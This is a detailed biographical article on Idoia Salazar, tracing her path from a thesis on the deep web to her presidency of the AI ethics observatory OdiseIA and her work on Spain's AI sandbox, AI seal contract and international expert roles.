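# Idoia Salazar: from journalism research to the presidency of OdiseIA

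## What did Idoia Salazar study, and how did she come to AI?

Idoia Ana Salazar García is a Spanish journalism scholar who has taught at Universidad CEU San Pablo, a private university in Madrid. She is president of OdiseIA, the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence, which she helped found in 2019. She has a doctorate in journalism, and her first research subject was finding reliable information online.

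### A thesis on the deep web

Salazar wrote her doctoral thesis, *Internet como fuente de información* (The Internet as a Source of Information), at CEU San Pablo under the supervision of Leopoldo Seijas. The university's repository dates the file to 2003. She asked what the internet offered a reporter as a source and how it was changing the job. Most of her attention went to the "Red profunda", or deep web, the part of the internet that ordinary search engines do not index. She thought it valuable and little known in Spain. (The dark web is something else: sites that people can reach only with special software.)

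The thesis is a survey of sources and contains no experiment. Salazar began collecting material around 1995, when the internet was becoming a mass medium. She took most of her documents from the web, reasoning that a thesis about the internet as a source should use it as one. She also used the archives of the news agency EFE and of the newspapers *El País* and *El Mundo*, exchanges on researchers' mailing lists, and interviews with four specialists, two of whom had run the newspapers' first online editions. An annex of more than a hundred pages lists deep-web resources by subject. She wrote that her main difficulty was too much information, with contradictory accounts and plausible documents of unknown origin.

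Salazar's explanation of the deep web starts with how a search engine works. When someone types a query, the engine searches its own database rather than the live web. Programs called spiders build that database by following links from page to page and recording the text they find. The database therefore leaves out pages that no links point to, pages behind a password, and pages their owners have marked as off limits to spiders. Search engines of the time could also read PDF files but skipped many of them because processing them cost too much. Most of the deep web, though, sat inside databases that produce a page only when a person fills in a form. Salazar compared the spider to a visitor at a locked library, who can note the address but can't read the books.

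She relied heavily here on *The Invisible Web*, a 2001 book by the search specialists Chris Sherman and Gary Price. Following them, she divided the deep web by the reason material was missing from search engines: the engines could index it but left it out, its owners had closed it to them, it required registration, or the engines could not read it. She preferred the word "deep" because much of the "invisibility" was a matter of cost or choice, and the rest depended on the technology of the day.

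One of her examples, also from Sherman and Price, is a World Bank database on the economics of tobacco control. A visitor picked a country and a type of report, and the site generated a page with the answer. A general search engine could find the page with the form, which was ordinary text, but not a report on Spain, for example, because that page did not exist until someone requested it. A reporter who wanted the Spanish figures had to know or guess that the database existed and search it directly. However, such a report usually had its own web address, and if someone linked to it from an ordinary page, a search engine's spider could follow the link and find the report.

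On the size of the deep web, the thesis contradicts itself. Salazar's main figure came from BrightPlanet, an American company, which in 2000 put the deep web at 7,500 terabytes against 19 for the searchable web, and at 400 to 550 times the size overall. To estimate the number of deep-web sites, BrightPlanet used a method called overlap analysis. Take two search services that list *a* and *b* sites, with *c* sites in common. If each service draws at random from the same whole, the total number of sites is

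N = (a × b) / c

In Salazar's example, each service lists 50 items and they share 25, so the total is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. She objected that the condition does not hold, because search engines differ in technology and some are more likely than others to reach a given site. When both services favour the same well-known sites, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. BrightPlanet itself presented its result as a minimum.

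Her other doubts suggest that BrightPlanet's estimate was too high. Many of the sources it counted were directories that any search engine could index, and the company was selling software for searching the deep web. Sherman and Price put the deep web at only 2 to 50 times the size of the searchable web. Yet Salazar's conclusions return to "approximately 500 times", a figure she had also listed among her starting premises. She reproduces BrightPlanet's list of the 60 largest deep-web sites, which together hold about 748,500 gigabytes. Two American government archives that few reporters would ever need, the National Climatic Data Center and a NASA data system, hold 585,600 of those gigabytes, or 78 per cent. Volume was therefore a poor measure of the deep web's usefulness to journalism. Salazar's claim that its information was of higher quality mattered more, but she argued for it without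 measuring it.

Her practical advice has aged better than the arithmetic. She advised reporters to use a specialised database when they knew the subject and its vocabulary, when they wanted one precise answer, or when the data had to be complete or recent. Otherwise, they should combine it with general search engines, directories and printed sources, since much material had never been put online. Before using a page, they should check who wrote and maintains it, how recent it is and whether a sponsor has an interest in it, then compare it with another source. Salazar did not accept that online information was less credible than any other, and thought journalists had the same duty to check information in every medium. She also expected journalists to become guides who added context and links they had verified to what they published.

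Salazar mentions AI only briefly in *Internet como fuente de información*. She describes projects to build spiders that would guess, partly with AI, how to fill in a database's form. She also reports on a 2001 conference at which Craig Silverstein, Google's director of technology, described a search engine that would understand spoken questions and answer in a warm voice. He thought it would probably arrive in 2260, but voice assistants and chatbots arrived about two decades after the conference.

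### From PRISA to the first books

By the time she finished the thesis, Salazar was working in online media. In it she thanks her colleagues at Inicia, an internet portal of PRISA, the media group behind *El País*, and mentions two years of experience in the field. According to the author's note to a later article, *Los robots y la Inteligencia Artificial* (Salazar, 2018), she worked in PRISA's digital media for 17 years in total. Neither document gives a start or end date, but she probably began in about 2000 and left in about 2017, since the thesis took its final shape around 2001 or 2002 and the 2018 note describes the job in the past tense.

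ESMH's *Scientist*, an undated profile from the European Science-Media Hub, lists her as "Project Coordinator and Head of the R & D department at Prisa Digital" alongside her role at OdiseIA, as though she had held both at once. If the 2018 dating is right, she had left PRISA before OdiseIA existed.

Her research at PRISA included competitive European Union projects on semantic web technology and its use in the group's products. The semantic web is an effort to attach machine-readable labels to online content so that a program can tell, for instance, that a word on a page is the name of a politician and not of a street. Her thesis dealt with a similar problem, that a search engine could store the words of a page without identifying what they were about. The PRISA work is probably what connected her interest in search to her interest in AI, though she gives no detailed account of the projects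 in these biographies.

Her first book, *Las profundidades de Internet* (The Depths of the Internet), presented the subject of her thesis to general readers. According to its subtitle, it covers access to information that conventional search engines do not find and the "intelligent future" of the web. Her second, *La revolución de los robots* (The Robot Revolution), is about how AI and robotics affect our future, according to its subtitle. The biographies don't include the publishers or years. The second book probably came out around the time Salazar was helping to set up OdiseIA, since it is missing from the 2018 note, which names only the first, but appears in the ESMH profile, which dates from 2019 or later. She wrote two more books with the AI specialist Richard Benjamins.

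### Robots in the newsroom

In 2018 Salazar was principal investigator of SIMPAIR (Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics), a research group at CEU San Pablo. She published her article on robots and journalism that year in the journal *Doxa Comunicación*. For it, she searched the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and Dialnet for earlier work, and drew on conferences, online forums about AI ethics and her years at PRISA.

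Nearly half of the article is a history of automata and of robots in novels and films. Salazar used it to support her argument that science fiction had taught the public to attribute human traits to algorithms, even a sense of right and wrong. She held that this made people quicker to fear the technology than to understand it.

The newsroom survey is short and mostly covers American outlets. Its best-known case is the *Los Angeles Times*, where the programmer Ken Schwencke wrote a program that turned official data into brief news items. On March 17, 2014, the newspaper was the first to report a 4.4-magnitude earthquake, three minutes after the tremor. The Associated Press used Automated Insights software to write up company earnings and baseball standings. *The New York Times* applied machine learning to the finances of its advertising campaigns and also used AI to produce and manage content.

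The main benefit she found was that machines could save journalists time by taking over documentation, analysis and simple data-based stories. The Associated Press reported that automation had freed 20 per cent of its staff's time for longer and deeper pieces. That figure comes from the agency's 2017 report on its own operations, which is also the source for much of Salazar's account of the newsroom. A second benefit was personalisation, as software might one day write many versions of a story to suit each reader's location, tone and time of day. In her thesis she had predicted that personalised news would not matter much in the near future, because most readers were content to let journalists choose the news for them. By 2018 she thought journalism was clearly moving towards personalisation.

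She put ethics and privacy first among the drawbacks. A program that learns from the material it processes can drift away from what its programmers intended, so she wanted rules and continued monitoring. Personalisation also depends on data about readers. She drew on the European Parliament's 2017 work on robotics, which proposed an ethical code for the people who design, make and use robots, not for the robots themselves. The article is less clear about supervision in practice. Salazar says at the start that editors at the *Los Angeles Times* always oversaw the automated stories, but later says that the earthquake program published without human intervention. Who is responsible for an error in such a story depends on which account is right.

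She concluded that journalists had to change how they worked while keeping the principles of journalism. If a machine gathers the data and writes the routine story, a reporter who can only interview and write has less to offer. The remaining work is to direct the machine, check it and add what it lacks. New jobs, such as automation editor and computational journalist, were already appearing, and she expected everyone in the profession to retrain throughout their careers. She also thought journalists should explain AI to people left behind by the speed of change.

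Newsroom practice in 2025 and 2026 broadly fits this forecast. Reporters and editors work alongside AI, but the tools have changed. The programs of 2018 mostly filled fixed templates from tables of figures, whereas today's language models transcribe, translate, summarise and draft on almost any subject. They also produce fluent but false statements. Salazar had credited the machines with speed and precision and did not count invented facts among the risks, so journalists now have to check for more than she expected. She also predicted, wrongly, that AI would make little headway in society without an international ethical code, because people would reject it. Chatbots reached mass use before any binding international treaty on AI existed.

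In 2021 she published an article on deepfakes with Ángel Gómez de Ágreda and Claudio Feijóo. Deepfakes are AI-made images, video or sound in which real people appear to say or do things they never did. The subject brought her back to verification, because a reporter learns little from examining a convincing forgery and has to ask the questions in her thesis about who published it and what else supports it.

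### Her post at CEU San Pablo

English biographies make Salazar's academic rank sound higher than the Spanish evidence supports. Her own 2018 note describes her as a doctor of journalism and "profesora" in the international degree programmes of the communication and humanities faculty. The ESMH profile calls her "Professor at the School of Communication", and madri+d's *Idoia Salazar García*, a 2023 event biography, calls her "Professor Dr.". In Spanish, a *profesora* is anyone who teaches at a university, and *profesora doctora* adds only that she holds a doctorate. A full professor is a *catedrática*, and none of these biographies uses that title for her, so "lecturer" is the safer translation.

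The madri+d biography describes her as a specialist in the ethics of AI but does not name the courses she teaches. It is the most recent of these biographies to list the CEU post, but does not show whether she still holds it in 2026.

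## How was OdiseIA founded, and what has it done under her presidency?

OdiseIA launched publicly on 17 September 2019 at Google Campus, Google's start-up centre in Madrid. Its name combines *odisea*, Spanish for odyssey, with IA, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. Fundación Pablo VI, a Madrid foundation linked to the Catholic Church, described OdiseIA as an independent non-profit association open to companies, universities, other institutions and individuals, and as the first observatory of its kind in Spain. This is the fullest account of the founding, but it comes from a participant, since the foundation's director general, Jesús Avezuela, sat on OdiseIA's first board.

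### The first board and its aims

Salazar sat on the first board with her later co-author Richard Benjamins, who led the responsible use of AI at the telecommunications company Telefónica. The other members included the journalist Mar Cabra, the air force colonel and cybersecurity specialist Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, the computer scientist Asunción Gómez and Mónica Villas, an engineer who had worked at IBM. Avezuela had legal experience from the Council of State, which advises the Spanish government. Francisco Polo, the secretary of state for digital affairs, and Rafael Rodrigo Montero, a senior official at the science ministry, attended the launch.

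OdiseIA set out to monitor how people used AI and to encourage uses that benefited society. In an undated article for Fundación Pablo VI, Salazar argued for practical work on particular cases, because general statements about AI were rarely valid. She also thought a good solution had to suit everyone involved, including the people affected by an algorithm's output. OdiseIA would also advise and teach.

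Her second aim was to change public opinion. She argued that people would welcome AI and lose their prejudices if they saw organisations using it responsibly, and that society would be slower to gain the benefits if public discussion stayed on machines replacing humans. This aim fits her 2018 complaint about science fiction, and it means OdiseIA has promoted AI from the start as well as watching for harm.

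### When Salazar became president

Salazar's biographies give her different titles at OdiseIA. Science Media Hub's *Idoia Ana Salazar García* lists her as "co-founder and member of the steering committee", Global CIO Forum's *Dr. Idoia Salazar* as co-founder and president, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Idoia Salazar* as "founder and president".

Most of the difference is probably due to timing. Salazar signed her article on the founding as founder and member of the *junta directiva*, the governing board, which is probably the "steering committee" mentioned in the first biography. She had become president by the time OdiseIA presented its plans for 2020 at CEU San Pablo, since Fundación Pablo VI described her as "Presidenta y cofundadora" in its report on the event. The report is undated, but an event about the coming year's strategy most likely took place in late 2019 or early 2020,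 so she seems to have become president within a few months of the launch. The report on the launch itself names no president.

"Co-founder" describes Salazar more accurately than "founder", because several people set up OdiseIA together. Benjamins is usually credited as a co-founder too. "Founder" isn't false, but on its own it suggests she started the association alone.

### Members and partners

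Part of the early case for OdiseIA was that Spanish companies said little about AI ethics. At the time of the 2020 presentation, only one of the 35 companies in the Ibex, Spain's main stock index, discussed ethics and AI in its annual report. OdiseIA planned to act as a think tank advising companies, public bodies and universities, and to publicise good practice.

OdiseIA brings together specialists from different professions and organises some of its work by subject, including health, law, defence and smart cities. A later, undated report by Fundación Pablo VI put their number at more than 150, from Spain and abroad. Among the best known was Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the report, OdiseIA's institutional partners included the consultancy PwC, the lawyers' mutual insurer Mutualidad de la Abogacía and the Colegio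 de Registradores, the professional body for Spain's property and company registrars.

An agreement between OdiseIA and CEU San Pablo to run joint research and training prompted that report. A committee of two OdiseIA board members, Salazar and Avezuela, and two deans of the university would oversee the agreement. Salazar therefore represented OdiseIA in a partnership with her own employer. This is fairly common in a small association run by academics, but it ties CEU San Pablo more closely to OdiseIA than an outside partner would be.

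OdiseIA's finances are harder to trace than its membership. At some point it ran a crowdfunding campaign called #SumateaOdiseIA ("Join OdiseIA"). According to an undated notice on Punt TIC, a Catalan government website, contributions would allow OdiseIA to become an independent association. The notice doesn't include the amount raised. Its wording is odd because OdiseIA had described itself as independent at its launch, but it suggests that the organisers saw small donations as a way to protect that independence.

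### GuIA, a guide for companies

OdiseIA's best-documented early project is GuIA, a guide to the ethical use of AI whose name plays on *guía*, Spanish for "guide". Panorama Audiovisual (2020) reported that OdiseIA started the project on 27 November 2020 at an event with IBM, Google, Microsoft, Telefónica and the government's state secretariat for digitalisation and AI. They wanted to turn ethical principles into concrete measures.

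Companies needed more than a list of principles. A company that accepts fairness as a principle still has to decide which groups of customers to compare, how large a difference in their results is acceptable, and who can stop a system that exceeds that limit.

The project produced PwC and OdiseIA's *GuIA de buenas prácticas en el uso de la inteligencia artificial ética*, a book of about 230 pages. Juan Manuel Belloto Gómez, the OdiseIA director responsible for GuIA, wrote the prologue. The book begins with the state of AI ethics and the role of the state secretariat, then analyses 27 initiatives from around the world. It goes on to cover the ethical principles that apply to AI, the laws related to each, and, at length, how to put the principles into practice. The last chapter before the annexes covers the next steps, which were to adapt the guide to particular sectors and to offer training.

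The guide's practical part has sections on the approaches of Google, Microsoft and IBM, followed by a "success case" from Telefónica. These sections run from page 71 to page 220, so about two thirds of the book is about four companies. The principles and their related laws take up fewer than 40 pages.

This is useful to readers in smaller companies because these four had already built review procedures and tools that others could copy. It is less useful for judging whether the procedures work, since companies have little reason to describe the cases their reviewers missed, and success cases by definition leave out failures. GuIA is best read as a collection of corporate practices, arranged around principles that OdiseIA and PwC selected.

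GuIA's effect on what companies did is hard to judge, but it gave OdiseIA experience in turning principles into procedures before its work on Spain's regulatory sandbox and AI certification.

### OdiseIA4Good

The OdiseIA4Good programme began as a hackathon, a short competition in which teams designed and presented AI tools to help vulnerable groups. OdiseIA organised it as part of the cAIre project, with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The first edition took place at Fundación Pablo VI from 25 to 27 February 2025. Fundación Pablo VI announced that King Felipe VI was the event's honorary president.

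Participants did not need a technical background, and the organisers wanted them to hear about problems directly from the people affected. According to Fundación Pablo VI, the teams had spent a month developing their ideas before they met for the three days in Madrid. The prize was a place in an OdiseIA incubation and mentoring programme to help the winners launch their projects.

That design addresses two common weaknesses of hackathons. Engineers often choose a problem because it suits a tool they already have, and listening to the intended users first helps prevent this. Teams also often abandon their prototypes when the event ends, and mentoring after the prize helps them continue.

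The second edition ran from 23 to 25 February 2026, again with Google.org and Fundación Pablo VI. Universities were also partners, among them UDIT (2025), which announced its role the previous November. Fundación Pablo VI reported that more than 100 people came to work with their teams, attend workshops and present their projects, and that the jury added three prizes because of ties. First prize went to Aula +, an AI tool for education that builds what its makers call "pedagogical memory". Fundación Pablo VI separately reported more than 200 proposals, a figure that probably includes ideas that did not reach the final in Madrid, since there were only about 100 participants.

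Francisco de Vitoria University, a private university near Madrid, entered seven projects, and two won awards. It also signed the OdiseIA Call to Action at the event. Its participation had grown since the first edition, which suggests that universities found the competition worthwhile. Whether vulnerable people have benefited depends on what the winners built afterwards, which attendance figures don't measure.

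### A foundation, and a campaign that raised €172

While preparing the second hackathon, OdiseIA's organisers were also trying to establish an OdiseIA4Good Foundation. They opened a campaign on Goteo, a Spanish crowdfunding platform, on 19 February 2026, four days before the event. They asked for at least €33,000 and hoped for €53,000. When the campaign closed on 31 March, four donors had given a total of €172, about 0.5% of the minimum. An update posted the same day included thanks to everyone and news of a second round to reach the higher target. This does not fit the recorded total, and the update may be standard text from the platform.

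The organisers expected to pay for the foundation by offering rewards to donors. Donors who gave €100 or more could vote on its priorities for the year. Those who gave €250 or more could attach their name to a chapter of a publication, for example on education or justice. The organisers offered companies packages from €500 to €5,000. At €1,000 a donor could choose among five versions of a sector report, and at €5,000 a company could name a scholarship, an award or a series of webinars. The description of the €2,500 package describes the vote on priorities as a way of "aligning support with corporate objectives".

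No one bought any of the corporate packages, so no company gained a vote this way. The offer is still a problem for a body that studies the effects of AI, because a vote on priorities can influence which questions researchers ask, even if donors don't influence the findings.

By October 2026 the OdiseIA4Good name covered more than a hackathon. Its website lists an observatory, a research laboratory, a centre for AI governance and ethics, and programmes in education and social impact. It has also set up a national network on AI and digital rights with the Observatorio de Derechos Digitales. The website's logo reads "Fundación OdiseIA4Good", so the plan for a foundation evidently continued after the failed campaign, although the logo does not confirm that the foundation is legally registered.

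### OdiseIA4Human

On 5 October 2026 the organisation launched OdiseIA4Human, which it describes as an international movement to turn AI from a threat into an ally. In the press release, OdiseIA (2026) named Salazar as spokesperson and gave her title as president and CEO of OdiseIA4Good. The release starts from "human–human alignment", the idea that people should agree on their own values and limits before asking AI to follow them. It addresses individuals, companies, schools and public administrations, and most of the programme is about work.

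The four lines of action are to understand, imagine, share and join in. Each has its own project:

- The OdiseIA4Human Report will examine trends and scenarios for AI's effect on work between 2027 and 2030, with a look ahead to 2035.
- The OdiseIA4Human Challenge will ask entrants to invent future professions that combine human abilities with AI. It absorbs the GenIA prizes, which come from CEU San Pablo's chair in generative AI and the consultancy Deloitte.
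- The OdiseIA4Human Summit, on 23 February 2027, will present research, practical experience and the Challenge's finalists.
- The OdiseIA4Human Community will be open to anyone who wants to contribute to responsible AI.

As of early December 2026, the summit is more than two months away, so the movement can be judged only on its plans. The plans for the report and the Challenge are specific enough to check later. The plan for the community is much vaguer, and the release includes no target for its size or for what its members should achieve.

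The release is also unclear about which organisation Salazar now leads. It names OdiseIA and OdiseIA4Good as joint promoters, which suggests two organisations, but then calls OdiseIA4Good the "evolution" of OdiseIA. The older name is still in use, and Salazar speaks for both.

### Corporate partners and independence

Companies have been involved with OdiseIA since its launch on Google's premises. A Telefónica executive sat on the first board, PwC became an institutional partner and co-wrote GuIA, and Google.org supported both hackathons. Deloitte is now connected to the OdiseIA4Human Challenge. Salazar has her own business interest in the field as co-founder and co-CEO of Raight.ai, which, according to the DES conference biography *Idoia Salazar*, works on responsible AI projects.

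These ties carry different risks. Google.org's support for a hackathon may improve Google's reputation, but it gives the company little influence over what OdiseIA concludes about AI. GuIA is a more serious case, because most of the book covers the practices of companies that an observatory would be expected to scrutinise. PwC and Deloitte also sell advice on AI, so they stand to gain when companies start paying consultants for help with responsible AI.

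A reasonable argument for writing the guide with companies is that they hold much of the knowledge about running AI systems, and a guide written without them might have been too abstract to use. Google, Microsoft and IBM also compete with one another, which makes it less likely that any one of them controlled the result. OdiseIA has also given a platform to views in favour of regulation. At the presentation of its plans for 2020, Avezuela said that the state "cannot give up" regulating technology.

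Partners are more likely to influence what OdiseIA chooses to study than to change its findings, and none of this shows that they have changed any. An organisation that depends on companies for money, expertise and publicity will find it easier to publish their good practices than to investigate their failures, and OdiseIA's main projects so far have been guides, competitions and training. Readers who want to know whether Google's or Microsoft's systems cause harm need evidence from investigators without those ties.

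OdiseIA has responded publicly by describing itself as independent and seeking small donations. Its claim of independence would be more convincing with a list of what each partner contributes and a rule that keeps donors out of decisions about research. The 2026 donation campaign raised less than €500, the price of one of the campaign's corporate packages.

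## What has she done for governments and international bodies?

Salazar's best-documented work for a government is a contract to develop a national AI seal, which Spain's economy ministry awarded in 2023 to a joint venture of OdiseIA and Deloitte. According to the World Economic Forum's undated biography, *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia*, she was also working with the government on its regulatory sandbox and on the design of AESIA, the agency that supervises AI systems in Spain. Official documents cover all three projects in some detail, but her own part in them is harder to establish.

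### How the sandbox worked

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which companies test AI systems against legal requirements. Spain set the rules for its own in November 2023, while the EU AI Act was still a proposal. The Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a promotion or public aid, and AI that forms part of a regulated product such as an insulin pump. The developer must manage the system's risks, check its data, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

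Only developers of high-risk systems could apply to the sandbox. Under the rules in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), companies and public bodies could apply if they had a base in Spain, or a link to a company there, and owned the intellectual property in their system. The system had to be on the market or reasonably close to it. Applicants had from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 to send a signed technical report and a declaration of ownership. Taking part was free, and the government did not pay participants.

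Evaluators scored each application out of 100, with up to 30 points for benefit to society or business, 25 for the type of organisations involved, 20 for innovation and only 5 for explainability and transparency together. That low weight makes some sense in a trial meant to teach companies to be transparent, but it means that being selected did not show that people could already understand a system.

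The state secretariat for digitalisation and AI accepted 12 systems and rejected 29 (*Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial*, 2025). The 12 included a credit-scoring system based on bank transactions, software that processes transcripts of emergency calls in Galicia, an age checker, a tool that ranks job applicants and an assistant for operators at Airbus. The secretariat normally took the two highest scores in each sector, so it rejected a Galician health service tool for searching medical records, which scored 67 points in a sector with many applicants, and accepted an employment tool that scored 54.

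Nine applicants were rejected because their papers did not show that their system was high-risk, which suggests that companies were struggling with the Act's most basic question. The sandbox admitted no systems from education, migration or justice, so it produced little experience with the AI that schools, border authorities and courts might use on people who can't easily refuse it.

AESIA (2025) puts the number of applications at 41 in a guide to the Act, while the ministry later gave 44. The resolution's case numbers run up to 44, but three of them (5, 12 and 38) are missing from the decisions, which probably explains the gap. Those applicants may have withdrawn or never completed their paperwork.

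Work with the participants began in April 2025 and had five phases:

1. Participants took courses on the Act's requirements.
2. They compared their system with those requirements and wrote a plan to close the gaps, with a timetable and an estimate of the effort.
3. They carried out the plan. A group of 40 outside experts was available to advise them from June.
4. They assessed their own system, declared that it complied and handed over the technical documentation. Officials reviewed the documents and ran a simulated conformity assessment.
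5. They planned how to monitor the system once it was in use.

Most of the paperwork came from the second phase. In a manual for the sandbox's checklists, AESIA (2025) lists 12 subjects for the company to examine, from risk management and data to cybersecurity and serious incidents. Each subject has a spreadsheet of suggested measures. For every measure, the company records how difficult it would be and whether it is already documented and in place.

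Suppose a company that ranks job applicants has a recruiter review every rejection but has never written the procedure down. It marks the measure as implemented but not documented, and the spreadsheet adds the task of documenting it to the company's plan. If the measure existed only on paper, the task would be to implement it. Companies could also propose their own measures, which the state secretariat accepted or refused.

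AESIA describes the Spanish sandbox as a "theoretical" test environment focused on training and advice. Companies did adapt their systems, but the conformity assessment was simulated, and other laws on their products still applied. Companies that finished received a certificate of participation and an evaluation report, but neither is legal approval to sell the system.

### What the sandbox produced

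The main result is a set of 15 guides, which the government published in December 2025. Two introduce the Act and 13 cover technical requirements, with accompanying checklists, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025). The data protection authority, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency also took part in the work.

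The guides are not binding and are meant to fill a gap until European standards are ready. AESIA expected those standards to focus on what companies must achieve, whereas the guides explain how to achieve it. AESIA said it would update the guides once the EU approved the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act.

The sandbox closed on 12 June 2026 with diplomas for 11 of the 12 systems, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). A bill the government approved on 26 May would allow other supervisory authorities to open sandboxes in their own sectors, and AESIA planned new calls for applicants. Eleven completions are a reasonable result for a first trial. The guides will be more useful if they also help companies without an expert on hand, which the sandbox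 could not test.

### The AI seal contract

In January 2023, the economy ministry invited bids to develop a national AI seal, a mark that a company can display to show that its system meets certain standards. According to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Anuncio de licitación* (2023), the tender had two parts with a combined estimated value of €4.3 million, one for the seal and the other for plans to protect vulnerable groups and build public trust in AI.

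On 20 July 2023, the ministry awarded the contract for the seal to "UTE Deloitte - OdiseIA", a temporary joint venture (UTE) formed to carry it out. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023) lists two bids, the winning one for €1,644,628 and the other for €1,851,398. The EU funded the contract through a project on AI's legal and ethical framework.

The contract is firm evidence that the state hired OdiseIA as well as consulting it. The notice gives one sum for the joint venture, so OdiseIA's share is unclear, as is the division of work between the partners. As president of OdiseIA, Salazar probably had a say in the project. Her 2025 biography for the DES conference says she is "currently working on the Official Certification on AI in Spain", which is most likely the same project.

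The tender allowed 30 months for the work but required it to end before 31 December 2025. The ministry awarded the contract in July 2023, which left the partners slightly less than 30 months. They also had to design the seal while the AI Act was still changing, because the EU did not adopt the final text until almost a year after the award. The Act has its own compulsory assessment for high-risk systems, so a Spanish seal is most useful for systems that the Act regulates lightly. The contract covers the development of a seal and does not show that any company has received one.

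### OdiseIA's part in the sandbox

The same contract may explain how OdiseIA came to work on the sandbox. The tender's full title includes "study services" on environments for testing AI systems, although neither part of the tender names these services. They fit better with the part on the seal, which the ministry classified as consultancy on IT auditing, than with the part on plans for vulnerable groups. If they belonged to the seal, Deloitte and OdiseIA were also responsible for studying how a sandbox should work.

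Two other details support this reading. Salazar's biography for MWC Barcelona, a technology trade fair, describes her work as the "configuration and development" of the sandbox, which sounds like preparation. AESIA also says technical contractors helped write the guides but does not name them in its introductory guide, so OdiseIA could be one of them. The ministry's announcements of December 2025 and June 2026 mention neither Salazar nor OdiseIA.

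OdiseIA therefore probably helped to prepare the sandbox, but it is less certain what it delivered. A large group deserves credit for the guides, including the participants, their advisers and several public authorities.

### The design of AESIA

AESIA is based in A Coruña, in north-western Spain. Its statute includes seals and test environments among its tasks (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023), so someone working on either project would have had reason to discuss the agency's design. Statutes do not normally credit advisers, and this one neither confirms nor rules out a contribution from Salazar. The claim that she contributed is based on her World Economic Forum biography, which does not describe what she proposed or which of her ideas the government adopted.

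esmartcity.es (2023) reported in December that Nuria Oliver, a member of OdiseIA's network, would take the seat on AESIA's governing council that represents Spain's AI community. Two government advisory bodies had selected her. Informal advice is harder to trace than a formal appointment like this one because it often leaves no public record.

The people who work on AI policy in Spain know one another well. La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026), a membership list from the prime minister's office, includes Claudio Feijóo, who wrote the deepfakes article with Salazar. It also lists María González Veracruz as both president of AESIA, the supervisory agency, and secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, the head of the department that ran the sandbox. Her dual role made it easier to pass on lessons from the sandbox, but it makes AESIA less independent of the government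 than it would be with a separate head.

### The chair in generative AI

Salazar directs a university chair called "Generative AI: challenges and risks". In Spain, a chair (*cátedra*) of this type is a programme of research, teaching and events that a university runs with outside money, so directing one does not make her a full professor.

Her World Economic Forum biography calls the chair an "ENIA International Public Chair". ENIA is the Spanish abbreviation for Spain's national AI strategy. According to her DES biography, the money comes from Next Generation EU, the EU's post-pandemic recovery programme. That funding was temporary, since member states had until the end of August 2026 to meet the targets attached to it. Neither biography gives the chair's budget or start and end dates, so it is unclear how long the chair can continue without new funds.

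The chair's most visible product is the GenIA prizes, its joint project with Deloitte. Prizes can draw attention to good projects, but they are weak evidence of research on the "challenges and risks" in the chair's title compared with studies or courses. Deloitte and organisations that Salazar leads have now worked together on a government contract, a university programme and a public campaign.

### International roles

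Salazar's biographies describe her international positions as memberships or places on expert teams, and none mentions an election. Organisations usually fill such positions by invitation or application.

Salazar's biographies are least consistent about her role at the European Parliament. The MWC Barcelona biography says she is "in the list of experts to assist" the Parliament's AI observatory, while the DES and World Economic Forum biographies describe her as a member of its expert team on regulation and governance. An expert on a list may never be consulted, whereas a team member would be expected to work with the observatory regularly. She may have moved from the list to the team, since the MWC biography appears to be the oldest of the three. Without a record of her appointment to a team, the list is the safer description. Neither role would have given her a vote on the AI Act, which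 was decided by the Parliament's elected members and the governments of the member states.

She is part of the expert team of the AI Governance Alliance at the World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation behind the annual Davos meeting. The alliance brings companies, governments and researchers together to discuss how to develop and regulate AI. It can publish recommendations but can't make rules. The forum's website includes her biography, which supports the connection but has little detail about what she has done there.

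Salazar's biographies list her as a member of Women4Ethical AI, a network of experts set up by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The network works for the equal representation of women in the design and use of AI, and supports UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Members are probably invited to join. They advise and campaign but have no authority over governments.

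Salazar is a member of the Global AI Ethics Consortium, an academic network that began at the Technical University of Munich. She is also a founding member of *AI and Ethics*, Springer's research journal. Journals have editors and editorial boards rather than members, so "founding member" most likely means that she joined the board when the journal began. Board members typically review articles or advise the editors.

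She has also advised the International Group of Artificial Intelligence. The MWC biography lists her as the group's adviser for Spain, and MIT Sloan Management Review lists her as a member of the group's global advisory board. These are probably the same position.

Her titles show that organisations in several countries consider her a suitable expert on AI ethics. They are much weaker evidence that she changed a policy, because a member may write half a report or attend one meeting. MIT Sloan Management Review provides more concrete evidence of her contribution, since it publishes her answers to its questions about AI, with her reasons. Reports that credit her by name, or minutes of meetings, would show what she contributed in her other roles.

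### Raight.ai and possible conflicts of interest

Salazar's World Economic Forum biography lists her as co-CEO of Raight.ai, her responsible-AI company, alongside her work on the sandbox, the seal and AESIA. She therefore appears to have held the public and private roles at the same time.

This creates a possible conflict of interest. Someone who helps design a seal learns early what companies must do to earn it and may influence how demanding it is. If her company also sells help with responsible AI, stricter or more complicated requirements could bring it customers. Public roles can also help a company attract clients. Deloitte was in a similar position, since its clients might want the seal. A possible conflict is not evidence of misconduct, and people who know enough to design a seal often work in the field.

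Several safeguards reduce the risk. The ministry awarded the seal contract through an open procedure and received a competing bid. The sandbox's rules require participants' information to stay permanently confidential, so nobody involved may use it to find clients or copy a product. The published guides are also available to Raight.ai's competitors. Salazar discloses the company in the same biography as her government work, so readers can see the connection.

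These measures do not deal with the possible value of knowing the seal's requirements before they became public. The usual remedies would be for Salazar to declare any Raight.ai clients that took part in the sandbox or wanted the seal and stay out of decisions that affected them.

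## What does she argue about living with AI and regulating it?

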